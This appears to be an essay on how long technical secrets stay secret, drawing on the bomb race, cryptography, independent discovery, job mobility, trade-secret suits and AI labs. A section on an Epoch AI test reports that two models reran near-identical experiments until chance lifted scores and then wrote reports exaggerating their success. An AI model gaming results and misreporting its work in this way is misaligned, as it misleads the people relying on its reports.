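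MacKenzie's dates for the first five nuclear powers allow a rough comparison.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Experienced designers to help? | Tried to copy a bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | Apparently not |
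| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

Every follower took longer than the Americans, which fits the claim that they had to reinvent much of the work, though the starting dates are debatable because the Soviet Union had a small programme before 1945. But the comparison does not show that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. Britain had veterans of Los Alamos and took longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. France apparently had neither a design to copy nor experienced designers, and took no longer than Britain. Money, political priority and the supply of plutonium probably mattered more. MacKenzie acknowledges that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken if a country had already had the material.

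Each new country's first test seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if designers can learn only by long practice. In the United States, the new Livermore laboratory failed in its first two tests in 1953, even though it had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis treats these failures as evidence that the documents were not enough. But Livermore was trying a new kind of core, so its failures are weak evidence about whether it could have copied an old one.

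More direct evidence comes from an experiment that Livermore began in 1964. It asked two young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb, and a third joined them a year later. After three years they had a design that the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified files on the project, calls "credible". Wellerstein (2012), who studied an earlier, heavily censored report, was more doubtful in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*. Livermore's reviewers had got different results from their own calculations and thought the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. One of the physicists recalled a senior researcher telling them that the explosion would have been comparable to Hiroshima. Even if the researcher was right, the physicists had designed the bomb only on paper and had not cast any explosives or handled any plutonium.

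Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it. This conclusion fits the evidence better than the idea that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Tacit knowledge can also become less important with time, as manufacturers build it into machines that anyone can buy.

### Does the four-year gap show that a lead survives spies?

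The case supports Kokotajlo's narrower claim that a thief may need years to use what it steals, but it does not show that the leader kept its secrets. The Soviet Union had the main design at about the time the Americans first tested it, then spent four years building an industry and learning to make the parts. The leak model assumes a follower can use an idea as soon as it leaks, so a more realistic model of the bomb race would add the time it takes to build something with the idea.

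Spying still shortened the American lead considerably. If Holloway is right, the lead would have been six or seven years without spying, which cut it by a third to two fifths.

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1953. Khariton insisted that the information from spies was wrong and that his colleagues developed the weapon independently. He had reason to defend them, because former intelligence officers were claiming the credit. But if he was right, the American lead shrank from four years for the atomic bomb to about one for the hydrogen bomb without much help from spies. By then the Soviet Union had reactors, plutonium and experienced designers. The first gap may therefore have depended more on how much the Soviet Union had to build than on how well the Americans guarded their secrets.

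An AI company that steals an algorithmic insight may already have most of what it needs to use it, including chips, data and engineers. It would then be more like the Soviet Union in 1952 than in 1945. A company without enough chips would be more like a country with a bomb design but no plutonium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* makes the related point that spying matters less if AI progress comes mainly from building larger systems than if it comes from a few abstract ideas. Stolen model weights have no good equivalent in the Soviet case, because they are closer to a finished bomb than to a blueprint, and no spy could copy a finished bomb.

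The comparison is also uncertain when research speeds up. If research becomes ten times faster but factories take as long to build as before, a follower without factories could still be years behind, however quickly it steals ideas. If construction also becomes ten times faster, a four-year gap shrinks to about five months. In either case, the leader would have little protection against a follower that already has the factories, because that follower could start using a stolen idea almost at once.

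The American monopoly on the bomb also did not give the United States control of the world. This is weak evidence against Kokotajlo's larger argument, because the Americans had a lead of only four years, and he thought that domination might take a lead of about thirty years at the pace of the industrial era.

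## How soon do rivals find the same idea on their own?

If Khariton was right that Soviet physicists worked out the hydrogen bomb for themselves, tighter American security would not have delayed the Soviet bomb. Rivals rediscover more ideas when they do more research, even if employees gossip and change jobs no faster than before.

### Lists of simultaneous discoveries

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made at about the same time. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises their conclusion that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, claims that independent teams invent almost all significant new technologies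 nearly simultaneously.

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "multiples" for discoveries that more than one person makes independently. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are multiples in principle, and gives the example of the English scientist Henry Cavendish. He left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other people made them again without knowing about his work. In the early 1770s, for instance, Cavendish worked out how electric force weakens with distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785.

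A leader cannot tell from lists of multiple discoveries how long its secrets will last, because the lists leave out ideas that only one person had. Merton (1963) pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians also usually don't know how many people worked on the same problem and failed.

New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that estimate how often researchers independently reach the same result. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten during a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in a shared database before publication, independent teams duplicated each other's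 work on 2.9% of proteins. For American patents, the figure was at most 0.02%.

If other researchers have a 2% to 3% chance of finding a given idea each year, the odds are better than even that nobody will find it within 20 years. The annual chance is equivalent to about 0.2% a month, within the range for the craft secrets in the earlier table.

The average paper is a poor guide to the ideas a leader most wants to keep secret, though, because more scientists work on problems that look important. The most popular group of proteins, for example, attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. New Things Under the Sun suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, which would give it only a 12% chance of going 20 years without being rediscovered. Rivals will therefore tend to rediscover the leader's best ideas first, provided they can tell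 in advance what is worth looking for. An idea that looks unpromising until somebody makes it work may stay secret much longer.

Construction Physics' *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026) examines how long 190 major inventions took to appear after they became technically possible, and finds that the wait was "Mostly not very long". This suggests that inventors usually search promising areas quite thoroughly. But the dates are an AI model's judgements, and the study measures the wait for the first inventor, not how much later a second would have followed.

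### Public-key cryptography

Two cases from cryptography can be dated better because both the secret and the public discoverers left records. Before the 1970s, two people exchanging encrypted messages first had to agree on a secret key. But in a wartime scheme from Bell Labs, the receiver added noise to a telephone line and then subtracted it, so the sender needed no key. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, this gave James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ the idea of public-key encryption in 1969. Anyone could encrypt a message with a public key, but only the recipient's private key could decrypt it. Ellis showed that this was possible in principle but had no practical method.

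Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, heard about the problem from his mentor in 1973. He recalls in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that he needed a calculation that was easy to do but hard to undo. He chose the multiplication of two large prime numbers and had the basis of a working method overnight. The recipient publishes the product and keeps the primes private. A few weeks after Cocks wrote up his method, Williamson (1974) described a different one in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*.

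The public discoverers knew nothing of GCHQ's work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the concept at a conference in June 1976. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that July that the two had little idea how to make it work. In August they found a method based on the same mathematics as Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, who learned of their discovery from *Scientific American*. GCHQ kept its own work secret until 1997, so for about 20 years it was hiding only its earlier discovery of methods that were already public.

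GCHQ gained little from using the idea. The agency had hoped to save money on distributing keys, but decided that the hardware would be too slow and expensive, and Cocks thinks that decision was right. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) argues that the agency never understood what it had. Unlike businesses and private citizens, soldiers seldom need to exchange secrets with strangers, and they receive their keys through a chain of command. No military device used public-key cryptography until the 1980s.

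The silence may also have helped because an agency that reads other people's messages benefits when those people lack good encryption. In 1979 a mathematician at the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, worried that the spread of such ideas would erode the agency's technical advantage. Bomgardner judges that the NSA kept doing its job successfully anyway.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The other secret lasted much longer and was more useful to its holders. In the early 1970s, a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the American government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that he and his colleagues had known by 1974 about an attack now called differential cryptanalysis.

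The attacker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher repeatedly mixes parts of the secret key into each message, but both messages in a pair get the same parts, so the key cancels out when the attacker takes the difference between them. In a given stage of the cipher, some input differences produce particular output differences more often than chance would. With enough pairs, the attacker can use these patterns to work out the key.

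IBM chose the tables inside DES to make such patterns rare. It published the tables but, after discussions with the NSA, not the reasons for them. An explanation would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. The tables strengthened DES against that attack, but some outsiders suspected IBM of hiding a deliberate weakness in them.

Biham and Shamir published the attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), 16 years after IBM knew about it. They had been working on it since 1988, so the lag to their starting work was nearer 14 years. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against a Japanese cipher, and Sean Murphy also published the method in 1990. Several people therefore found it almost together, after more than a decade in which nobody had found it publicly. The leak model's constant monthly chance fits this pattern badly. Biham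 and Shamir added a note about IBM's earlier knowledge to their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, as Coppersmith had revealed it shortly before they sent the book to the publishers.

| Idea | Found in secret | Found in public | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of public-key encryption | 1969 | 1976 | 6 to 7 years |
| Cocks's method | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
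| Williamson's method | January 1974 | August 1976 | 2.6 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years |

IBM used its secret knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to make a better product, the DES cipher. To break full DES with this technique, an attacker would need the target machine to encrypt more than a thousand trillion bytes of text chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible. Secrecy also let the United States keep a tool that other countries may not have had, although nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how often it used the tool against them.

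Both lags come from a time when few people outside governments worked on cryptography, and they might have been much shorter in a crowded field. The two cases are known only because the holders eventually disclosed them, which usually happens after a secret has lost its value.

### Knowing that something is possible

*Technology as a Search Problem* (Potter, 2026) describes invention as a search through an enormous number of possible designs, most of which don't work. If each clue rules out half of the remaining designs, ten clues are enough to find the right one among 1,024. Construction Physics' *The Invention Algorithm* adds that the search gets considerably easier once the inventor has the basic concept. At GCHQ, some of Ellis's colleagues thought his concept was "crazy". In public research, the team at MIT had Diffie and Hellman's published concept to work from, and found Cocks's method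 within about a year of their announcement.

As Hiroshima showed, just knowing that somebody has succeeded can also change what a follower does. Suppose a follower thinks there is only a 20% chance that a result is achievable, and that if it is, exactly one of ten approaches will work. Trying an approach takes a month, and success would be worth 20 months of work. The first attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, so its expected value is 0.4 months of work, and the follower doesn't try. Once the leader demonstrates the result, the first attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and an expected value of two months of work, so it is worth making.

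The news also changes what a follower can conclude from failure. If five approaches have failed and the follower knows that one of the ten works, the next one has a 20% chance of working. Without the news, the chance is about 2%, because five failures also make it more likely that none of the ten works. Many followers would give up at that point.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is a recent example. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to work through problems at length before answering. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of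 its method. Moonshot AI announced a similar model on the same day, so at least two companies had followed o1 with much the same approach.

Rivals had OpenAI's announcement and performance graph to guide them, so rediscovering the approach without help would probably have taken longer than four months. OpenAI had been working on it since at least November 2023, 14 months before R1. Whether DeepSeek developed R1 independently is also disputed, because OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. However, reinforcement learning was a well-known technique, and DeepSeek might have tried it on reasoning without OpenAI's example.

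The spread of GPT-3 shows that knowing an idea may not be enough to reproduce it. OpenAI described its methods in a long paper in 2020 but did not release the model's weights. Ben Cottier, who studied how other organisations produced similar models, found that the main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people with the right engineering skills. Two attempts in his database apparently failed: PanGu-α, from the Chinese company Huawei, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had set out to replicate GPT-3.

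DeepMind had both the chips and the people. After training its better model, it waited a year, until December 2021, to describe it publicly. A leader that watches only for announcements may therefore think a secret is safe long after a rival has caught up, much as Ellis misjudged Diffie and Hellman.

### Can AI models reinvent a method they have never seen?

If AI could search for ideas, a follower might rediscover them without hiring more researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an early test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The idea to be rediscovered was SDPO, a technique people had recently developed for improving language models after their initial training. With SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

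Epoch gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing on AI chips and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access during the test. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or a generous 35% if the slowdown its method caused in training is ignored. Even that improvement apparently came from copying older methods. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, then wrote reports that exaggerated their success.

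Newer models had probably read the paper during training, so they no longer had to discover the idea themselves. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original researchers' score, so the models had trouble both finding the idea and carrying it out.

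*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), which reports a separate evaluation, also suggests that AI agents lack creativity and judgement. But Epoch tested only one technique, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on the task than models would have done a year earlier. If AI can't yet invent such methods without help, it can't rediscover them for followers by itself, but it can't produce new secrets for the leader by itself either. A leader with much better unreleased models might be an exception.

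Publishing an idea can now also put it in the training data of every rival's next model. If the idea is kept secret, a follower's AI would have to find it from scratch.

### What happens when everyone's research speeds up

In the leak model's example, secrets escaped at a rate of one sixth a month. Suppose half of this comes from human leaks, meaning people who talk, spy or change jobs, and the other half from rediscovery. Each then contributes 1/12 a month. Now both sides' research becomes ten times faster, while people go on talking and moving as before. Human leaks stay at 1/12, but rediscovery rises to 10/12, so the new leak rate is

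1/12 + 10/12 = 11/12 a month

The leader makes 100 private discoveries a month instead of ten. Its stock of private ideas settles at about 109, which is 100 divided by the new monthly leak rate of 11/12. The stock was 60 before, and it would have grown to 600 if the leak rate had not changed. If all the leader's progress is in-house, its lead in clock time falls from six months to about 1.1 months.

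Going even faster barely helps. At a hundred times the old speed, the stock settles at 119 ideas, and it can never pass 120, because rediscovery rises in step with discovery. The maximum depends on how much of the original leak rate came from rediscovery:

| Share of leaks from rediscovery at first | Stock after a tenfold speed-up | After a hundredfold speed-up | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 6,000 | None |
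| 10% | 316 | 550 | 600 |
| 50% | 109 | 119 | 120 |
| 90% | 66 | 67 | 67 |

A small amount of rediscovery thus matters a lot once research is fast. In the second row, rediscovery causes only a tenth of leaks at first, but more than half after the tenfold speed-up. Better security against spies and gossip would then help much less than before.

Nobody has measured the right share for AI. If companies rediscovered each other's ideas only as often as scientists duplicate an average paper, about 0.2% a month, the stock would reach roughly 540 ideas after a tenfold speed-up. The equal split assumes that rediscovery alone would take a year on average. That looks reasonable for a major idea, since R1 came 14 months or more after OpenAI's early work, but rivals may take longer to find many small engineering tricks because nobody is looking for them.

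### Followers who cannot keep up, or look elsewhere

The calculation assumes that the follower speeds up as much as the leader, but it may not if the leader keeps its best AI research tools to itself. If the leader's research becomes ten times faster and the follower's only twice as fast, rediscovery rises to 2/12 a month and the total leak rate to a quarter a month. The leader's stock then settles at 400 ideas.

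A follower with equally good AI may still lack the chips to run it or to test what it suggests. A shortage of chips mattered for replicating GPT-3, even with a published paper to follow. It would matter more for a secret method, because the follower would also need chips for the experiments that fail.

Followers may also search in the wrong place. New Things Under the Sun describes a study of scientists during the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. The topics of the two sides' papers grew further apart each year until the war ended, which we would not expect if rediscovery were very common. Poor communication delayed the maser, a forerunner of the laser, even in peacetime. Its ingredients had been available for decades, but physicists and engineers knew too little of each other's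 fields to put them together.

Secrecy could slow rediscovery by keeping rivals from seeing work that would point them toward the same idea. AI companies are much less isolated than wartime scientists were, since they can study each other's products and hire each other's staff. They also compete on many of the same tests, which encourages them to look for the same improvements.

When rivals do pursue different research, the leader also misses out on what they learn. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had largely neglected. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years asking everyone in America who might know how to solve a certain problem. After the Iron Curtain fell, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

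## How much knowledge moves when people change employer?

Hiring someone who already knows an idea is usually quicker than rediscovering it. Britain once banned its artisans from emigrating for this reason, but companies today rely mostly on contracts and lawsuits. These can't stop people from using their own skills in a new job, and it is often hard to distinguish those skills from a company's secrets.

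### How soon do rivals find out?

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published what seems to have been the first systematic study of how quickly companies' technical secrets leak, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. If such details stay secret for an average of one year, the leak rate is one twelfth a month, half the invented rate in the leak model's example. But that rate covers every route, including gossip, suppliers and taking products apart, so job changes explain only part of it.

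A rival that knows how a product works still needs time and money to make its own version. In an earlier study of 48 new products, which Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, imitators needed on average about 70% of the time and 65% of the money that the innovator had spent. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had practical know-how that its patents did not disclose. If a product took three years to develop, and a rival learns the details a year after launch and then needs 70% as long, the rival's version will appear about three years after the original.

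Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations to measure the spread of published research among 200 large American companies. Scientists most often cited another company's paper 3.3 years after it appeared, and a colleague's paper after 1.8 years. Knowledge took about a year and a half longer to reach another company than to spread within one, even though it wasn't secret. Part of the difference probably comes from slow journals, since colleagues can read a paper before it is printed.

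Engineers also trade know-how without changing jobs, so a company may lose secrets even if nobody leaves. In *The Sources of Innovation*, Eric von Hippel (1988) explains that much of what engineers need is too specialised to appear in any publication, and that the people most likely to have it work for competitors making similar products. An engineer who helps a rival can expect a favour in return.

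### Secrecy, patents and being first

In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked research executives in more than 100 industries to rate ways of protecting an invention from one to seven. Secrecy scored 4.3 for manufacturing processes but 3.6 for products, which rivals can buy and examine. Patents scored 3.5 for processes and 4.3 for products. Being first scored above five for both. When an AI company sells its models online, customers can see the answers but not the training methods, so the scores for processes may fit it better.

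Seven years later, Cohen and colleagues surveyed 1,478 American industrial laboratories. In most industries, companies now put the least emphasis on patents and the most on secrecy and being first. Many took out patents for other reasons, such as to block rivals' related inventions or to have something to bargain with. A patent can make copying easier, because the inventor has to publish a description. Mansfield's firms thought patents would have made two of their unpatented products easier to copy.

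### What the law lets people take with them

A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. General skill and experience belong to the employee. Researchers acquire both kinds of knowledge at once, which makes them hard to separate. A researcher who has seen a training method fail may be forbidden to tell a new employer about the failure, but can't reasonably be expected to suggest trying the method again.

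California's courts tend to favour the employee. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* cites a 2020 case that Apple won after hiring people from a smaller company, Hooked Media. The court held that punishing workers for using their own knowledge in a new job would amount to imposing a non-compete clause on them after the fact. Such clauses, which forbid employees to work for a competitor for a set period after leaving, are void in California, and since 2024 employers there have had to tell their staff so.

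Courts have sometimes taken the opposite view, that a person cannot do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. The chipmaker AMD used this argument to win a court order that kept former employees off Hyundai's flash-memory work for more than six months, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). By the time the order expired, the technology had changed and the secrets were worth much less. The same delay protects the old employer more when research is faster, because the technology changes more before the delay ends.

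### Did free movement help Silicon Valley?

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's rule against non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, since Massachusetts enforced them. Engineers in California could leave to join a rival or start a company. Each company lost some secrets this way, but it also gained knowledge from the engineers it hired from other companies. No company had a reason to give up its own protection first, so it helped that the state removed everyone's at once.

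The two regions also had different universities, investors and customers, so the comparison cannot show how much the law mattered. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying states that changed their rules. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that when a state made non-competes easier to enforce, companies spent more on research, perhaps because they worried less about losing the results. But inventors changed jobs less and fewer new companies started. After an average-sized change, the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, was 16% to 19% lower, and the loss grew over time and lasted at least ten years.

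Johnson and colleagues present evidence that the fall in patents reflects less innovation, not just more secrecy. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, also used changes in state law and found a 13% fall in patenting, mostly among established companies. A later version, *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, reports a larger effect on the most novel patents. These results support Gilson's argument but do not show that leaked secrets were the reason, since inventors may also do better work when they are free to find a job that suits them.

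Letting workers change employers freely may help a state as a whole without helping its trailing companies catch up. He and Wintoki (2026), in *Worker Heterogeneity and the Effect of Non-Competes on Firm Performance*, found that when states weakened non-competes, the most productive inventors tended to move to the most productive companies, which also made most of the gains in profit and growth. If AI researchers behave the same way, free movement may widen a lead, because the leader gains its followers' best people and their knowledge.

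### Liang Mong-song and the chip race

Liang Mong-song worked for almost 20 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and many others. He helped develop its FinFET process, in which part of each transistor stands up from the chip like a fin. According to AppleInsider, he left in 2009 after failing to win promotion to head of all the company's research. He later became chief technology officer of Samsung's System LSI group, which designed and made chips in competition with TSMC.

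TSMC sued Liang, accusing him of giving Samsung details of its 28-nanometre process. It claimed that his help had let Samsung leap ahead to the next generation, which Samsung called 14-nanometre and TSMC called 16-nanometre. In January 2015 the brokerage CLSA estimated that TSMC would lose 80% of Apple's additional processor orders, worth more than a billion dollars, because of its delay with FinFET.

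In May 2014 Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court barred Liang from working for Samsung in any capacity until the end of 2015. Liang argued that the ban violated his right to work, but the Supreme Court ruled against him in August 2015, about four months before the ban was due to end. According to Display Daily's *TSMC Wins Ruling Against Former Executive*, the court thought his working at Samsung would severely damage TSMC's competitiveness. The law firm TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) adds that the order forbade him to disclose TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff, so that Samsung could not use him to recruit more of them.

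It is less clear what the courts decided about the secrets. 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple’s A9 chip business* reported a finding, based on outside experts' comparison of the two companies' methods, that Liang had revealed secrets that let Samsung copy TSMC's process. The court spokesman in CIO's *TSMC wins case in trade secret battle with Samsung* described only what Liang must not do. Similar methods alone are weak evidence of copying, since chipmakers buy machines from many of the same suppliers and solve the same problems.

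If Liang did bring TSMC's methods with him, Samsung could use them because it already had the factories and engineers. Even so, it didn't get ahead of TSMC until about 2015, six years after he left TSMC. In 2017 he moved again, as joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which began producing its own 14-nanometre FinFET chips two years later. The timing suggests he helped, but SMIC also had substantial government support, and nobody knows how long it would have taken without him.

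### AI companies hire and sue

In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Researchers have kept moving between the leading companies, as Noam Shazeer did a year later, and lawsuits have followed. Mondaq reports that plaintiffs filed 1,552 trade-secret cases in American federal courts in 2025, a record and about 20% more than in 2024, with a sharp rise in cases about AI.

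Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. Li had been one of its first 20 or so engineers and, according to PPC Land's description of the complaint, had access to every part of its technology. xAI alleged that he copied confidential data to his own storage three days before resigning to join OpenAI, and asked the court to keep him from working there. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any of xAI's secrets.

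xAI then sued OpenAI too, accusing it of hiring several employees to get at confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports, she found that it pointed to eight people who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI. xAI might have claims against a couple of the employees, she wrote, according to heise online's *No plausible claim*.

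The amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he had revealed how it used reinforcement learning and other late-stage training to build its Grok 4 model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed this version on 15 June. She held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal secrets or knew that he had, and that even if he had, merely hearing them did not make OpenAI liable. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*, she also considered it routine to ask job candidates about their past work.

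xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI, has appealed, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. On 30 September Lin refused OpenAI's request for about $1 million in legal fees, because xAI's allegations had failed without being baseless, as Konnath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*.

Apple has done better so far with a suit about hardware. In July 2026 it accused OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware chief Tang Tan and a former Apple engineer, Chang Liu, of stealing product and manufacturing secrets. It alleged that Liu kept an Apple laptop and used it to download dozens of files after joining OpenAI, and that Tan asked candidates to bring real parts to their interviews. In August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even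 More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

At a hearing on 14 October the judge said he was "highly likely" to issue an order against OpenAI. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* that the company then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination. OpenAI denies the allegations. It has also accused a former employee who returned to Apple of sending over a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. Nobody has yet proved either accusation at trial.

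Apple could cite downloads and physical parts, whereas xAI's case against OpenAI rested on what Li said in a meeting. The law therefore seems to protect files much better than ideas people can remember. Lawsuits may still make employees more careful. According to SSTI, Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis found that in the semiconductor industry, where patents are common, departing inventors spread less knowledge when their old employer had a reputation for suing over patents. An AI company with few patents would have to build that reputation through trade-secret suits, which are harder to win.

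### How much does a departing researcher know?

AMD's chief litigation counsel told the Los Angeles Times that each departing employee probably took away "millions of dollars of trade secrets in his head". The secrets in an AI researcher's head could be worth far more, because one small insight can improve every later model. On this view, rivals offer huge salaries partly to buy what a researcher learned at the leader's expense.

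Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that there is so much to learn. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), written with help from a colleague, he guesses that an insider's private information is about as useful to him as hearing everything 2.5 months earlier than he otherwise would. The median answer among the AI company staff he asked was similar. He thinks that, despite compartmentalisation, an ordinary technical employee gets more than half of the information that the company's chief executive has and Shlegeris lacks.

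His main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind the best private ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. If the leaders had many powerful secret methods, the gap should be larger. He acknowledges that open-weight developers' methods look better than they are because these developers have probably distilled the leaders' models.

Shlegeris gives two examples of important secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI also kept its reasoning method secret for about ten months before it released o1, though he has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method. He suspects there are fewer such secrets now.

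Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months can't be applied directly to a competitor. He was judging how useful the information would be for making AI safe, and he considers most new algorithms unimportant for that purpose. A rival company might pay a great deal for a trick that cuts its training costs by 5% but has no effect on safety. Shlegeris also hears a lot of gossip from people inside the companies, and his estimate covers only what they know beyond this. It may therefore be low because secrets leak quickly, rather than because there are few of them.

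If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, a company 2.5 months behind in methods needs roughly 24% more computing power. That gives the leader a modest advantage. If algorithms improved ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, the company would need almost nine times as much. Shlegeris expects something like this change. A leader whose AI speeds up its own research could delay its releases, and the gossip he relies on might stop reaching him.

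How valuable a secret is and how often it leaks through job changes are also separate questions. Suppose 50 people know a secret, 1% of them leave for a rival each month, and one in five of those who leave reveals it. The chance of a leak is then about 10% a month, and the secret lasts ten months on average. If only ten people know it, it lasts 50 months. Companies could reduce the number of people who know a secret by compartmentalising research or, eventually, by having AI do more of it.

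Salaries don't settle the disagreement, because a company may pay for talent as well as secrets. The old employer can go on using a method that a former researcher reveals, but when a very productive researcher leaves, it also loses the discoveries that person would have made next. A follower that hires such a researcher may therefore catch up with the leader even without learning any secrets.

Researchers could test Shlegeris's view by asking people who recently changed employer, in confidence, which of their old employer's important methods were new to their new colleagues. If the colleagues usually knew the methods already, he is right that companies have few important secrets from one another. The companies' training records would be better evidence. If hiring from a leader brought valuable secrets, the newcomer's team should soon need less computing power to reach the same performance,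 and the improvement should come from methods the leader was already using. If the newcomer was hired mainly for talent, the gains should build up more slowly and include methods that neither company had before.

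## How do ideas escape from AI companies, and would they escape faster?

People take ideas with them when they change jobs, and these moves are easy to see. AI companies also lose ideas through careless talk, theft by insiders, computer break-ins and distillation. These losses are harder to count because companies seldom announce them and may not notice them. The evidence is limited to experts' judgements, one numerical forecast and a few known cases, but it allows a rough test of Kokotajlo's guess that leaks would become only a little more common as research sped up.

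### What makes an insight hard to guard

Ten of the 20 experts attended Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the others contributed separately. The experts judged which ways of obtaining an insight were feasible for attackers of five strengths, and whether five increasingly strict sets of defences would stop them. The researchers then compared the answers to find where a defence was too weak or stricter than necessary.

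Short insights leak more easily than long ones, and an insight is safer if few employees need it. But engineers can't apply a technique they have never heard of, so useful ideas tend to spread inside a company. Outsiders can also detect some insights by studying the product. Rivals could see that OpenAI's o1 reasoned at length before answering, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

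Insights also stop giving an advantage when something better replaces them or a rival finds them independently. The researchers think some advantages last only weeks and others last years. If faster research shortens these periods, a thief will have less time to benefit from each stolen insight.

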